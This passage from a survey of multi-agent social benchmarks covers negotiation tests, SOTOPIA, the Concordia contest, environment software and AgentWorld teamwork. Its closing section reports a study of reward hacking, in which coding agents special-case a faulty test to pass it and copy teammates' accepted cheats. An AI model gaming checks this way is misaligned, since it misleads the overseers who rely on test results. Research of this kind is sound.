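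Leibo and colleagues proposed using the latest agents as co-players in later versions of the test. This would keep the co-players from falling too far behind the agents being tested, but it would make scores from different versions hard to compare. When OPRE fell to last place in 2022, Agapiou and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was the new scenarios, the new component or changes in the computing setup. A tester can reduce this problem by keeping some old co-players in each new version and reporting the scores from games with them separately.

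Some co-players are too easy to exploit. One Melting Pot scenario puts a single evaluated agent among seven co-players that nearly always cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, and the intended strategy is to betray them. Self-interested agents that used the simplest algorithm scored 30.9 points, while those trained to maximize the group's average score got 5.7. When each type played only with its own kind, the group-trained agents had earned almost three times as much as the self-interested ones.

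Co-players that retaliate do not necessarily solve this. In another scenario, the co-players cooperate until somebody has betrayed them twice, then betray everyone they meet. The self-interested agents still won, by 52.3 points to 8.7. Much of the punishment falls on players that did not betray them. Retaliation deters betrayal better when it targets the betrayer, so a tester should check that it does before treating a low score as a failure to cooperate.

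A narrow range of co-players is harder to fix. Each Melting Pot co-player has a style that its designer thought of, so even 250 scenarios can miss ways that real partners are inconsistent, distracted or kind. Dizdarević and colleagues trained partners on a large collection of human Hanabi games. These partners should be closer to real players, but only in that game. The team released only 3,079 of the games, to encourage methods that need little human data. Language models can play a wider range of characters, but that doesn't show that they are good substitutes for people.

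Using the evaluated model for every role is also risky. Copies may share an arbitrary convention, as Gemini 3 Pro's did, and score far better together than they would with unfamiliar partners. They may also do worse, as GPT-5.2 did when it relied on a nonexistent understanding with its copy. A self-play score is appropriate for a developer whose product consists entirely of copies of one model. For an agent that will negotiate with other companies' agents, the co-players should include models from several developers. The tester should report the score with each of them, because an agent can have a good average and still fail every time with one partner.

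## Incentives, private information and conversation

The players' shared situation determines which skills an agent needs. The three flatmates have to negotiate because their wishes partly conflict. If each of them liked a different chore, they could settle the rota in one sentence. Carla hasn't mentioned her late shifts, so Ada has to win enough of her trust to find out about them, and may then need the discretion not to tell Ben. If the flatmates could only vote, Ada would have no chance to persuade anybody. If Ben grimaces while agreeing to clean the bathroom, Ada can respond to the grimace only if she can see his face.

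A tester can add or remove these features one at a time. For example, running the same game with and without conversation shows how much conversation matters. A later section describes such an experiment.

### Bargaining with a private limit

Suppose a seller will not accept less than $60 for a used bicycle and a buyer will not pay more than $100, and neither knows the other's limit. Economists call these limits reservation prices. Any price between $60 and $100 is better for both than no sale, and negotiators call this range the zone of possible agreement. Within it, the seller wants a higher price and the buyer a lower one. At $70, the buyer gets $30 of the $40 at stake, or 75%, and the seller gets 25%. If the buyer's limit were $50, no price would suit both, and they should walk away.

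In December 2026, Yale University publicized an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading AI models. The notice, Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), doesn't name the models or the winner. It very probably refers to *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), which has the same number of negotiations, the same number of models and mostly Yale authors.

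Each of the five models played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 items. A deal was possible for only 400 of the items. The players could write whatever they liked to each other for up to ten rounds, but a price was binding only if they entered it with a separate command. Software can therefore calculate every result without interpreting the conversation, where a remark that similar bicycles sell for $70 could be an offer, a hint or just a fact.

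The table shows the average share of the available gain that each model captured when a deal was possible, counting failed negotiations as zero.

| | As buyer | As seller |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 46.3% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.1% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.0% | 54.7% |

Sellers had an advantage because they named the first price. OpenAI's o3 used it most aggressively, opening at about three times its minimum price while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then came down fast enough to sell 96% of the items it could have sold. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accommodating buyer. It gave way quickly and paid the most, yet reached the fewest deals, 86%.

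The 200 impossible deals exposed a different weakness. When o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below its own minimum in 11.5% of these cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%, but both rarely did so with other buyers. A test where a deal is always possible would miss this weakness, because it cannot distinguish an agent that recognizes when no deal is possible from one that would agree to anything.

Bergemann and colleagues associate o3's success with high opening offers, well-judged concessions and patience. But every model had instructions to open aggressively, pace its concessions and walk away when appropriate, and o3 may have done best partly because it followed them best. All five models date from 2025 or earlier.

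An MIT competition in which people wrote instructions for negotiating agents favored a gentler style. According to Walsh, who described it for MIT Sloan, warmth was associated with better results, while aggressive agents sometimes got good terms but were more likely to reach deadlock. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) treats warmth and dominance as separate qualities. If they are separate, the two findings are easier to reconcile, because an agent can ask for a great deal and still be pleasant.

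### Acting for a user

When an agent bargains for someone, lawyers and economists call that person the agent's principal. Human representatives such as attorneys owe their principals care, loyalty and confidentiality, and a test can check whether an AI agent fulfills similar duties.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which some agents buy on behalf of customers and others sell on behalf of businesses. A customer might want a Mexican restaurant that serves empanadas and has free parking. The customer's agent searches for restaurants, asks them questions, receives proposals and pays. It does not know in advance which restaurants can fill the order or at what price, and the restaurants do not know the customer's budget.

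The best models got close to the best possible result for customers, but only when the search tool worked ideally, and they did much worse as the market grew. All of them strongly favored the first proposal they received, so responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did. Microsoft later reported that the highest rate at which agents accepted the first proposal was 93%. Accepting a good first offer can be sensible when searching further takes a lot of effort, but these agents let businesses win by being quick, a weakness that appears only when several sellers compete.

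Microsoft's SocialReasoning-Bench, from May 2026, goes back to two players in order to measure more precisely how well an agent serves its user. In its calendar task, the user values each free meeting time between 0 and 1. Its sales task works like the bicycle example. The measure of the result, outcome optimality, is the share of the available value that the user gets:

outcome optimality = (v − v_min) ÷ (v_max − v_min)

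Here *v* is the value of the agreed deal to the user, and *v_min* and *v_max* are the values of the worst and best deals that both sides could accept. A bicycle buyer who pays $70 scores 0.75. Hua and colleagues use the same formula as a reward for training negotiators, and the reward is 0 if the two sides fail to agree.

A careless agent can score well if the other side happens to make a generous offer. Microsoft therefore also measures due diligence, which is the proportion of the agent's decisions that match those a simple reference program would have made in the same position. This program gathers information before acting, opens with a proposal that favors the user, and concedes only when better options have failed.

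In the calendar task, Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 0.5 on both measures 90% of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so 63% of the time. In the sales task, GPT-4.1 scored below 0.5 on both measures 95% of the time. The other three models were usually diligent but still got poor results about 90% of the time. Microsoft attributes this to a lack of ability. Alternatively, the reference program may bargain poorly, so that agents gain little by imitating it. Testing the program against the same seller would help settle the question.

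Some of the other parties were hostile and tried to extract private information or push the user into a bad deal. In the calendar task, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused them with any regularity, and the other three models' results fell substantially. Microsoft suggests that bad intentions are harder to spot in a friendly request for a meeting than in a sale.

These tasks test whether an agent stands up for its user, but not whether it can find a solution that pleases everyone. The other party's preferences for meeting times are the reverse of the user's, and every dollar the buyer saves costs the seller a dollar, so no agreement is better for both sides than another.

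The assistant also receives the user's preferences as exact numbers, whereas a real agent has to find them out. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), Claude agents traded books for the company's employees, each after a chat of about five minutes with its user. The agents ranked 61% of pairs of books in the same order as their users did, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mainly because agents knew too little about the people they represented, not because they traded badly.

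### Private goals and secrets

Many current tests build on *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), the collection of role-playing scenarios that includes the sale of the antique chair. It has 90 scenarios and 40 characters, each with a personality, an occupation and a secret. Friends, relatives and romantic partners can see everything in each other's profiles except the secrets, acquaintances see a few basic facts, and strangers see nothing. Each character also has a goal that the other can't see. A conversation can last up to 20 turns, and on each turn a player can speak, gesture, act, stay silent or leave.

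Zhou and colleagues then had GPT-4 grade each player on seven dimensions.

| Dimension | Range | What the judge considers |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0 to 10 | How far the character achieved its goal |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether it behaved naturally and in character |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Whether it learned anything new and important |
| Secret | −10 to 0 | Whether it kept what it wanted to hide |
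| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the relationship improved or suffered |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Whether it broke laws or norms |
| Material benefits | −5 to 5 | Whether it gained or lost financially |

The score ranges reflect a judgment about what counts as success. A player gets no credit for keeping a secret or obeying the law, because Zhou and colleagues treat both as minimum expectations. But telling someone a secret can also build trust, so it can lower one score and raise another, and the tester still has to decide which matters more.

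GPT-4 was the best of the four models tested in 2023, but in the hardest scenarios it achieved its goals significantly less often than people did. Models also tended to give away secrets. These results are now mainly of historical interest, but the method has lasted longer, as have doubts about using GPT-4 as the judge. Its grades were a reasonable substitute for human grades on goals, money and relationships, but less so on the other dimensions, which include secrets.

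Later tests rely less on a judge's impression. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) introduces HICO-Bench, which checks whether the plan two players agree on fits both players' private conditions. The conversation also has to support the plan. If Ada happens to give Carla the kitchen instead of the bins, but nobody has mentioned Carla's shifts, the rota works but does not count. Players earn nothing extra for asking questions, since Carla might volunteer the information. This avoids rewarding agents that interrogate people to look attentive.

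In *CalBench* (2026), agents with private calendars schedule meetings that arrive one at a time, when their calendars already contain other commitments. The test compares the disruption they cause with the least possible, calculated from all the calendars. The agents could make scheduling easy by sharing their full calendars, so the test also takes privacy into account.

### The Concordia contest

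Concordia is open-source software for simulating worlds made of text, in which a player can attempt anything it can put into words. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest 2024* compares these worlds to tabletop role-playing games, in which one person, the game master, describes the scene and decides what happens when the players act. In Concordia, the game master is a language model.

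Suppose a fruit seller named Maeve is haggling with a customer named Linnea. The game master tells Maeve what she can see and hear. The agent playing Maeve combines this with her memories and writes, in ordinary sentences, what she tries to do. The game master decides what actually happens, records it as an event and tells the characters what they observe. Another call to a language model scores the outcome.

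The contest took place at NeurIPS 2024, a major AI conference. It drew 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. Every agent ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google. The teams supplied only the harness, which could manage an agent's memory or give the model questions to consider before acting. This kept richer teams from buying a better model, but it also meant that the contest compared harnesses, not models.

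There were five families of scenarios.

| Family | Situation | Skills that the organizers expected it to require |
|---|---|---|
| Reality show | Contestants talk, then make their choices in games such as the prisoner's dilemma | Persuasion, calculation, following conventions, discouraging antisocial behavior |
| Pub | Friends with different favorite pubs decide where to go, and some pubs may be closed | Persuasion, coordination, handling hidden information and social networks |
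| Haggling | Two to four merchants bargain over fruit | Negotiation, calculation |
| Labor | Workers choose between striking for better pay and earning their wages | Persuasion, calculation, discouraging antisocial behavior |
| State formation | Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders, and their elders have to satisfy their own people | Persuasion, negotiation |

Agents in the Melting Pot contest could win by eliminating their co-players. The Concordia organizers tried to prevent this by designing situations in which an agent usually does well only by finding gains for both sides. They again tested each agent in both the majority and the minority. The final test had 14 new scenarios, with different times, places, co-players and numbers of players. Each character had its own life story, which the teams could not see in advance. Some co-players were uncooperative, to test whether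 agents trusted everyone blindly.

The agents averaged 0.43 on a scale from 0, the lowest possible score in a scenario, to 1, the highest. Only five were significantly better than the organizers' baseline, a "rational agent". Several teams said that their agents had done much better in the practice scenarios, so the agents may have adapted too closely to those scenarios.

The organizers ranked the agents with Elo, a chess rating system explained in a later section. The top five then played against one another and the baseline. Megamind, which chose an "expert" personality to suit each situation, fell from first place to last, behind the baseline. The winner had ranked fourth in the first stage. Its designer had made it look for common ground with the other players while still considering its own expected profit. Other ways of combining the first-stage results ranked the winner anywhere from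 second to thirteenth. The contest therefore identified a group of stronger agents more reliably than a single best one.

The average agent's expected score was 10 to 20 percentage points lower when a scenario required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behavior. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in persuasion, while the weakest agents were poor at discouraging antisocial behavior. In the labor scenarios, for example, a strike fails if too many people keep working, so the strikers have to persuade them to stop or punish them for continuing.

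The apparent effect of persuasion may partly come from other differences between haggling and the other families, because the organizers listed persuasion as a requirement of every family except haggling. Gemma 2 9B was small even for 2024 and sometimes produced nothing relevant. The results are weak evidence about how well current models persuade people or enforce norms.

### When the game master is inconsistent

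Unlike ordinary software, a language model may not apply the same rule every time. Suppose Maeve offers Linnea first pick of next week's apples in return for a better price today. The game master might treat this as a binding promise in one run and as small talk in another, so two agents could make the same offer and get different results.

Repeating the scenario many times averages out random differences of this kind, but not a consistent bias. If the game master tends to let eloquent characters succeed, an agent can raise its score by writing well, even if its offer would not have persuaded Linnea. Smith and colleagues do not report how often the game master ruled the same way on the same action. Many teams noticed that what their agents said often did not match what they eventually did, and attributed this to the limits of language models. A tester could measure the game master's part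 in such problems by giving it the same situation and action repeatedly, and then rewording the action without changing its meaning.

A pleasant manner can also sway judges. Smith and colleagues had a language model summarize the agents' behavior. The summary included praise for Maeve for balancing assertiveness with flexibility. But Maeve had told Linnea that she paid two coins for each apple, then offered to sell them for one and a half, and later for one and a quarter. Unless she was lying about the cost, she was offering to sell at a loss.

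The simplest remedy is to give the game master less to decide. In the reality show, contestants first talk freely and then commit to a choice in a separate phase. Bergemann and colleagues do much the same by separating binding offers from messages. Agents can still persuade each other, and ordinary software can calculate the result. This works less well for promises and threats that the designer did not anticipate, and handling those is the main reason to have a game master.

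### Reading faces

All these tests use only text, where a character's discomfort is visible only if somebody describes it. *Can Agents Read the Room?* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds pictures. Its benchmark, AgentViSS, has 240 scenes based on the first season of the sitcom *Friends*, with a stylized group picture and a portrait of each character. In one scene, Chandler says he is fine, but his face and posture show that he is not, and Monica has to respond to what she sees. Image software can redraw the portraits with new expressions as the conversation develops.

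Each character has four tasks. It must stick to an assigned way of handling information, such as honesty or deception, and an assigned way of handling conflict, such as competing or avoiding. It must also adjust to the other characters' words and expressions, and bring about a particular social outcome. Language models judge whether the character achieved each task, and partial success earns a quarter of the credit for full success.

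Seven models played under two conditions. In one, they described the pictures in words before deciding what to do. In the other, they worked directly from the pictures. The table gives their average scores out of 100.

| Task | Describing the pictures first | Using the pictures directly |
|---|---|---|
| Handle information as assigned | 93.9 | 94.0 |
| Handle conflict as assigned | 95.1 | 94.4 |
| Adjust to other characters | 49.6 | 31.2 |
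| Achieve the social outcome | 75.2 | 73.6 |

The models were much worse at adjusting to others than at playing their parts, especially when they did not describe the pictures first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 71.8 to 34.1. Each model wrote its own descriptions, so it could evidently see a good deal in the pictures, but it often did not use what it saw unless it had first put it into words. Wan and colleagues similarly conclude that the difficulty lies in connecting perception with decisions. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, scored highest at adjusting directly from the pictures, with 40.9.

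These scenes are an imperfect substitute for reading real people. The models may know *Friends* from their training data. The model playing a character also chooses the character's facial expression, whereas people often reveal feelings they are trying to hide. GPT-5.4 wrote the tasks and was both one of the judges and one of the seven models tested. It did not obviously favor itself, since it came last at playing its assigned part.

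### Instructions that dictate the behavior

The scores of about 94 for playing an assigned part show that models can follow instructions. An agent that deceives others when told to has shown that it can deceive, but not that it would do so without being told. The same problem affects any role-play in which the instructions include the behavior the tester wants to measure. For example, Bergemann and colleagues' models were following instructions when they opened with extreme prices.

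Such instructions are reasonable in a test of ability but misleading in a test of how agents usually behave. Microsoft's software gives the agent no guidance by default, but a tester can add an instruction to push back on the user's behalf or to get the best possible outcome (*Running benchmarks*).

In SocialReasoning-Bench, guidance of this kind raised GPT-5.4's outcome score by 0.21 in the calendar task and 0.12 in the sales task, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4.1's score hardly changed. Part of GPT-5.4's poor performance without guidance therefore came from too little effort on the user's behalf, and the guidance corrected some of that. GPT-4.1 either lacked the ability or did not follow the guidance, and the score alone cannot distinguish between the two.

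Anthropic re-ran the book market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model affected how well agents negotiated more than the instructions did. A tester can make the same comparison by running each model without guidance and with several versions of the instructions. If a small change in wording reverses the ranking of the models, the test has measured the wording at least as much as the models' social skill.

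## What software must handle when many agents share a world

A test can include secrets, side deals and votes only if the software supports them. Suppose Carla sends Ben a private note, but the program that runs the simulated flat keeps one message log that everybody can read. Ada reads the note, and the tester can no longer learn whether Carla is discreet or whether Ada can find out what Carla is hiding. The requirements below each make some social skill testable, and the next section covers how well existing environments meet them.

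### One-agent and multi-agent interfaces

An interface is the set of commands through which an agent and an environment exchange information. The standard interface for agents that learn by trial and error is Gym, which OpenAI introduced and which continues as Gymnasium. At each step, the agent receives an observation and returns an action. The environment then returns a new observation, a reward and a signal indicating whether the game has ended.

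This loop has no place for a second player's action. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026) points out that Gymnasium does not allow several agents to interact. A designer can still write Ben and Carla into the environment, like the dishwasher, but a tester then cannot swap in a different Ben without changing the environment.

*PettingZoo* (Terry, Black and colleagues, 2020) offers two interfaces for environments with several agents. In the parallel interface, the environment collects an action from every agent, updates the world once, and returns a separate observation and reward to each. In the turn-by-turn interface, the environment selects one agent at a time, gives it an up-to-date observation, and takes its action before selecting the next.

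The parallel interface is faster with many players. But in chess, the waiting player has to submit a dummy move every turn, and learning programs work poorly when a player drops out and the lists of players change length. The turn-by-turn interface avoids both problems but becomes slow with more than about 10,000 agents. Terry and colleagues prove that any game in one form has an equivalent in the other, so the choice affects speed and the risk of errors, not which games can be represented.

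### Separate observations and independent control

Agents can't show that they are good at finding out what others know unless each has its own view of the world. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces 65 tasks in which a group has to choose between several options and each member knows only some of the facts.

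In one task, four agents choose among three refuges. All four know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, and that West City and East Town are ready to receive people. But one agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The other two each know half of the reason to avoid the tunnel to East Town. The group can see that North Hill is the right choice only if the agents combine these facts.

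Across 15 models, groups with divided facts chose correctly 30.1% of the time, while a single agent with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. The agents in groups mostly discussed what everyone already knew. Human groups showed a smaller gap on three of the tasks, with 38.5% correct after discussion and 60.4% correct when everyone had all the facts. The comparison with a single agent is a little unfair to the AI groups, because GPT-4.1 wrote most of the tasks and Li and colleagues kept only those it usually solved with all the facts. Even so, the problem would not have appeared in a program that gave every agent the same observation.

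Each player also needs its own decision-maker, with separate instructions and memory. One model can control several players, as long as each call to it contains only what the player it is acting for knows. Otherwise the test cannot measure persuasion, as with the single-writer conversations described earlier.

### Simultaneous and ordered moves

In rock, paper, scissors, a player who sees the other's move first can win every time. Moves must therefore be simultaneous when testing whether an agent can anticipate another's move, and sequential when testing how it responds to an offer. But programs usually process even simultaneous moves one at a time, and the order can change the result.

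Terry and colleagues found such a case in an open-source version of Cleanup, a game much like the dirty-river game in Melting Pot. An agent cleans by firing a beam up to five tiles long, which stops at the first dirty tile it hits. In their example, one dirty tile is near the agents and another lies behind it, where only Agent 2's beam can reach. Agent 1 fires first and cleans the near tile, so Agent 2's beam passes over it and cleans the far one. If the two agents swap numbers but keep their positions and actions, the agent that can reach the far tile fires first. Its beam stops at the near tile, and the far one stays dirty.

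This error went unnoticed for years. A tester who always ran the evaluated agent as Agent 1 could have mistaken an effect of the numbering for a difference in helpfulness.

With the turn-by-turn interface, the second agent sees before it acts that the near tile is already clean. Going first can still be an advantage, so the tester should also vary the order. For a secret vote, the software has to hold back every choice until the last player has voted.

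A second case concerns rewards in a game called *pursuit*, where eight hunters earn points by surrounding randomly moving targets. The targets moved after the hunters but before the program checked for captures, so good teamwork sometimes earned nothing. Terry and colleagues corrected this by swapping two lines of code. Agents trained on the corrected game earned 22% more reward on average with one learning method and 16% more with another.

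### Worlds that do not wait

Group chats have no turns, so people have to decide when to speak as well as what to say. *Time to Talk* (Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky, 2025) tested this in 21 games of Mafia between people and one language-model agent. In Mafia, players talk to work out who belongs to a secret mafia, and vote suspects out. The agent's harness repeatedly prompted a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to decide whether to speak now. If the output was yes, a second call generated the message, and the harness delayed it by about a second per word to imitate typing.

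The most talkative players were the most likely to be voted out, so it mattered when players spoke. The agent's timing was close to the human players', and they picked it out 59.6% of the time after the game. A version in which everyone spoke once per round could not have tested timing.

Slow models have more serious trouble when the world keeps changing while they reason. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) observes that most test environments for language-model agents either stay still or pause while the model reasons. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) illustrates the problem with the arcade game Frogger. The model finishes reasoning, moves up and survives if the game waits, but if the game keeps running, its state changes before the model has produced an action.

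*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models in six games, including Snake and Tetris, both with the game paused for each response and with it running continuously. GPT-6.1-sol took about 19 seconds per response, and Jev took about half a second. When the games paused, GPT-6.1-sol did better than Jev in five of the six. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51. These games test control, not social skill, but in a negotiation the other agents could easily reach a deal before a model with a 19-second delay responds. Pausing the world gives slow models a fair chance to show how well they reason, but it leaves out interruptions and missed moments.

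### Private and public messages

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) varied only who could read the messages. Five players each received 20 points a round and chose how many to put into a shared pool. The software multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally, so each point contributed was worth 1.6 to the group but only 0.32 to the player who gave it. Six models played, each with copies of itself.

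Players contributed something in 59% of their decisions when they could not talk, 92% when they could send public messages, and 70% when they could send only private ones. Seyedin and colleagues suggest that public messages create norms, while private ones allow side deals that nobody can enforce.

The harm from private messages is less certain than the benefit of public ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash contributed in 55.5% of its decisions without messages and in 31.5% with private messages. But in another experiment in the study, apparently under the same rules and also without messages, it contributed 96% of the time. With only five games per condition and results that vary this much, the figures for a single model are unreliable.

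A test needs a public channel to show whether an agent can rally a group, and a private channel to show whether it can keep a secret or make a side deal.

### Lasting names and memories

Agents can earn a reputation only if others can recognize them later and remember what they did. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026) studied this in Avalon, a game in which a secret minority tries to sabotage missions and the group votes on whom to send. Five copies of GPT-5.1 played 50 games in a row, keeping the same names while their roles changed at random. After each game, the software revealed the roles, and the agents wrote notes about one another for later games.

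In the last 30 games, the two players with the best reputations got 150 places on approved teams, 46% more than the 103 that went to the two with the worst. Since all five players were the same model with random roles, their reputations probably began with luck and then persisted because of the notes. A tester who used team places to measure skill would have been misled.

Sometimes a tester wants to stop agents from tracking one another. *SODE* (2026) hides partners' identities in a society of five agents, so that nobody can build a reputation with a particular partner. The organizers of the Mafia games gave people new names each time for the same reason. Software should let testers either preserve or conceal identities, and should also support repeated play with one partner, because the results can differ. *CoopEval* (2026) found that repeated play with the same partner sustained cooperation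 among language models much better than information about a player's past did.

### Newcomers, departures and human players

When a player leaves, the software has to stop asking for its moves, decide what happens to its belongings, and let the others continue. Researchers can then test whether an agent can take over someone's job or bring a newcomer up to date. A departure also changes the remaining players' situation. In the Mafia games, people spoke more as others were voted out, and the agent adjusted its share of the conversation to the number of players left. *Multi-Robot Open Adaptive Teaming Across Unseen Environments, Partners, and Scales* (2026) isolates the effect of changing membership by testing drones both in fixed teams and in teams whose members join or leave partway through.

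Human players need screens, instructions, a waiting room, and someone to play with. McDonald and Gonzalez's Multi-User Gymnasium provides these for environments that use the Gymnasium or PettingZoo interface. The game runs in a web browser. *NiceWebRL* (2025) does something similar for environments written with JAX, a programming library for fast parallel computing.

Network delay is the hardest part. If the game runs on a central server, every key press must reach the server before the player can see its effect. At 30 to 60 frames a second, this delay can make a game unplayable for people with slow connections. The Multi-User Gymnasium can instead run the game in each player's browser, using a method called rollback. Each browser guesses the other players' moves and continues the game. If a guess is wrong, the browser rewinds and replays the last few moments. Without some way to handle delay,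 testers can study how an agent behaves only with other programs, not with people.

### The cost of adding players

If every player sends a private message to every other player each round, *n* players send *n*(*n* − 1) messages. Five players send 20 and twenty send 380.

Rereading costs much more. A language model does not remember earlier calls, so the harness usually sends it the whole history again before each move. Models process text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. With *L* tokens per message and *R* rounds, the total that players read is:

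tokens read = n(n − 1) × L × R(R − 1) ÷ 2

The last part comes from adding up the number of earlier rounds to read in each round, which is 0 in round 1, 1 in round 2, and so on. The table assumes 100 tokens per message and 50 rounds.

| | 5 players | 20 players |
|---|---|---|
| **Messages per round** | 20 | 380 |
| **Tokens written** | 100,000 | 1,900,000 |
| **Tokens read** | 2,450,000 | 46,550,000 |

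Quadrupling the number of players makes all three figures 19 times as high. Doubling the number of rounds doubles the writing but roughly quadruples the reading. A public chat reduces the writing, since twenty players then send 20 messages a round instead of 380. It doesn't reduce the reading, because each player still receives 19 messages a round.

*Cross-Modal Memory Compression for Efficient Multi-Agent Debate* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) derives nearly the same formula for debates. It uses *n*² in place of *n*(*n* − 1) because the agents also reread their own messages. In the paper's example, three agents working on school mathematics problems used about 59,000 tokens in five rounds.

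A harness can avoid this growth by limiting what each step passes on. *Green SARC* (2026) attributes the growth to resending the full history, and reports that such limits made a simulated 40-step process 4.7 times cheaper. In a social test, however, the omitted text might include Ben's promise to clean the bathroom, and the harness would then be at fault if Ada failed to hold him to it.

### Fast simulators and slow models

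Agents that learn by trial and error may need billions of moves, so the simulator's speed matters a great deal. In *JaxMARL*, Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues (2023) rewrote common multi-player games so that thousands of copies can run at once on a graphics processor. The table shows steps per second when agents move at random.

| | Original, one copy | JaxMARL, one copy | JaxMARL, 10,000 copies |
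|---|---|---|---|
| **Overcooked** | 1,900 | 3,600 | 17 million |
| **Hanabi** | 2,100 | 1,400 | 5 million |
| **A StarCraft battle** | 83 | 540 | 2.7 million |

Most of the speedup comes from running many copies at once. A single copy of Hanabi is slower than the original, and the StarCraft battle is an approximate remake. Training was about 14 times faster for a single run and up to 12,500 times faster for many simultaneous runs. Testers can use this speed to train many varied co-players and try them in many combinations. *SocialJax* (2025) applies the same approach to games in which individual and group interests conflict, because earlier versions ran on slower ordinary processors.

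A faster simulator barely shortens games played by language models. The original Overcooked took about half a millisecond per step, while GPT-5.1 averaged 7.5 seconds per decision in Ellawela's games at its lowest reasoning setting and 107 seconds at its highest. If twenty such agents act one after another for 50 rounds, a game takes about two hours at the lowest setting and 30 hours at the highest. If they choose simultaneously and the model can answer all of them at once, those times fall to about 6 minutes and an hour and a half.

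### AgentWorld

*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these requirements in one large test of teamwork, set in an online role-playing game. It has 100 tasks written by people, plus 100 variants written by a language model. The agents work in teams of 3 to 20, with different skills, belongings and starting places. Each agent sees only its own surroundings and learns about the others' plans through chat.

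In the first task, a lumberjack, a woodworker and a wizard have to make a magic staff. The staff takes five sticks and a bead, and the woodworker can turn each log into four sticks, so the team needs at least two logs. The team also has to pass the materials along. Simple commands such as "harvest" and "attack" handle walking and fighting, so that clumsy controls do not lower the score.

The original game runs in real time, but Shu and colleagues made it turn-based so that others could repeat the test. The tasks have limits of 25 to 55 rounds, with an average of 38, although the paper's summary describes tasks of more than 50 rounds.

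The table gives results for the tasks written by people. Every team consisted of copies of one model, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a model works with unfamiliar partners.

| | Tasks completed | Messages per task | Useful actions, all tasks | Useful actions, completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 52.0% | 11.0 | 32.0% | 60.9% |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 45.0% | 26.6 | 29.4% | 65.3% |
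| **GPT-5 Mini** | 36.0% | 44.1 | 20.6% | 57.1% |
| **DeepSeek R1-70B** | 20.0% | 7.5 | 12.5% | about 63% |

Shu and colleagues find the useful actions by working backward from the action that completed the task, such as crafting the staff. For each earlier round, GPT-4.1 judges which actions helped make a later useful action possible. The score is the fraction of all actions that were useful. In one run of the staff task, 12 of 27 actions were useful, or 44%. A person who checked 84 of these judgments agreed with 69.

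Shu and colleagues conclude that less than a third of agents' actions contributed to success, even for the best model. This understates the teams' useful work, because every action in a failed task counts as useless. Gemini's teams met 71.5% of the checkpoints on average, so some of their work in failed tasks must have been useful. In completed tasks, about 60% of actions were useful for every model, and most of the difference between the models came from how often they completed tasks.

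Communication clearly helped. Gemini's success rate was 54.3% in the normal setup, 22.9% when its agents could not send messages, 28.6% when one agent had all the roles and belongings, and 60.0% when one agent could read every message and coordinate the team. The normal setup's score is from a subset of 35 tasks. The other scores apparently also come from a smaller set, since 22.9% and 28.6% are impossible with 100 tasks, so the comparison probably still holds. The team may have outperformed the single agent partly because it had more actions per round.

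More messages did not mean better teamwork, though. Sending a message uses up an agent's turn, and in failed tasks, 26% of GPT-5 Mini's actions were chat messages. DeepSeek's teams had the opposite problem and on average sent nothing until round 5. Shu and colleagues also sorted 61 communication errors by Gemini's agents into six types.

| Type of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Out of date or redundant | 37.7% | Asking about sticks after the staff is finished |
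| Wrong role or person | 16.4% | A miner asking others for coal |
| Factual error | 14.8% | Naming the wrong kind of gold |
| Declaring success too early | 11.5% | Announcing that all the jewelry is ready before the last ring |
| Empty politeness | 11.5% | Offering help without giving any |
| Contradictory or impossible plan | 8.2% | Continuing to search for bowls after everyone else has died |

The most common type suggests that the agents had trouble tracking what their teammates had already done, which is partly a failure of theory of mind.

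### Cheating that spreads between agents

Some behavior is rare in agents that work alone but common in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) demonstrated this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models. The agents received programming problems in which one test of their code expected a wrong answer. They could pass this test only by cheating, for example by writing code that recognized the test and returned the wrong answer. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report any task they could not complete as specified.

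GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. Vaid then put it in teams of 4 and 16 that shared a record of everyone's earlier code, labeled to show whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

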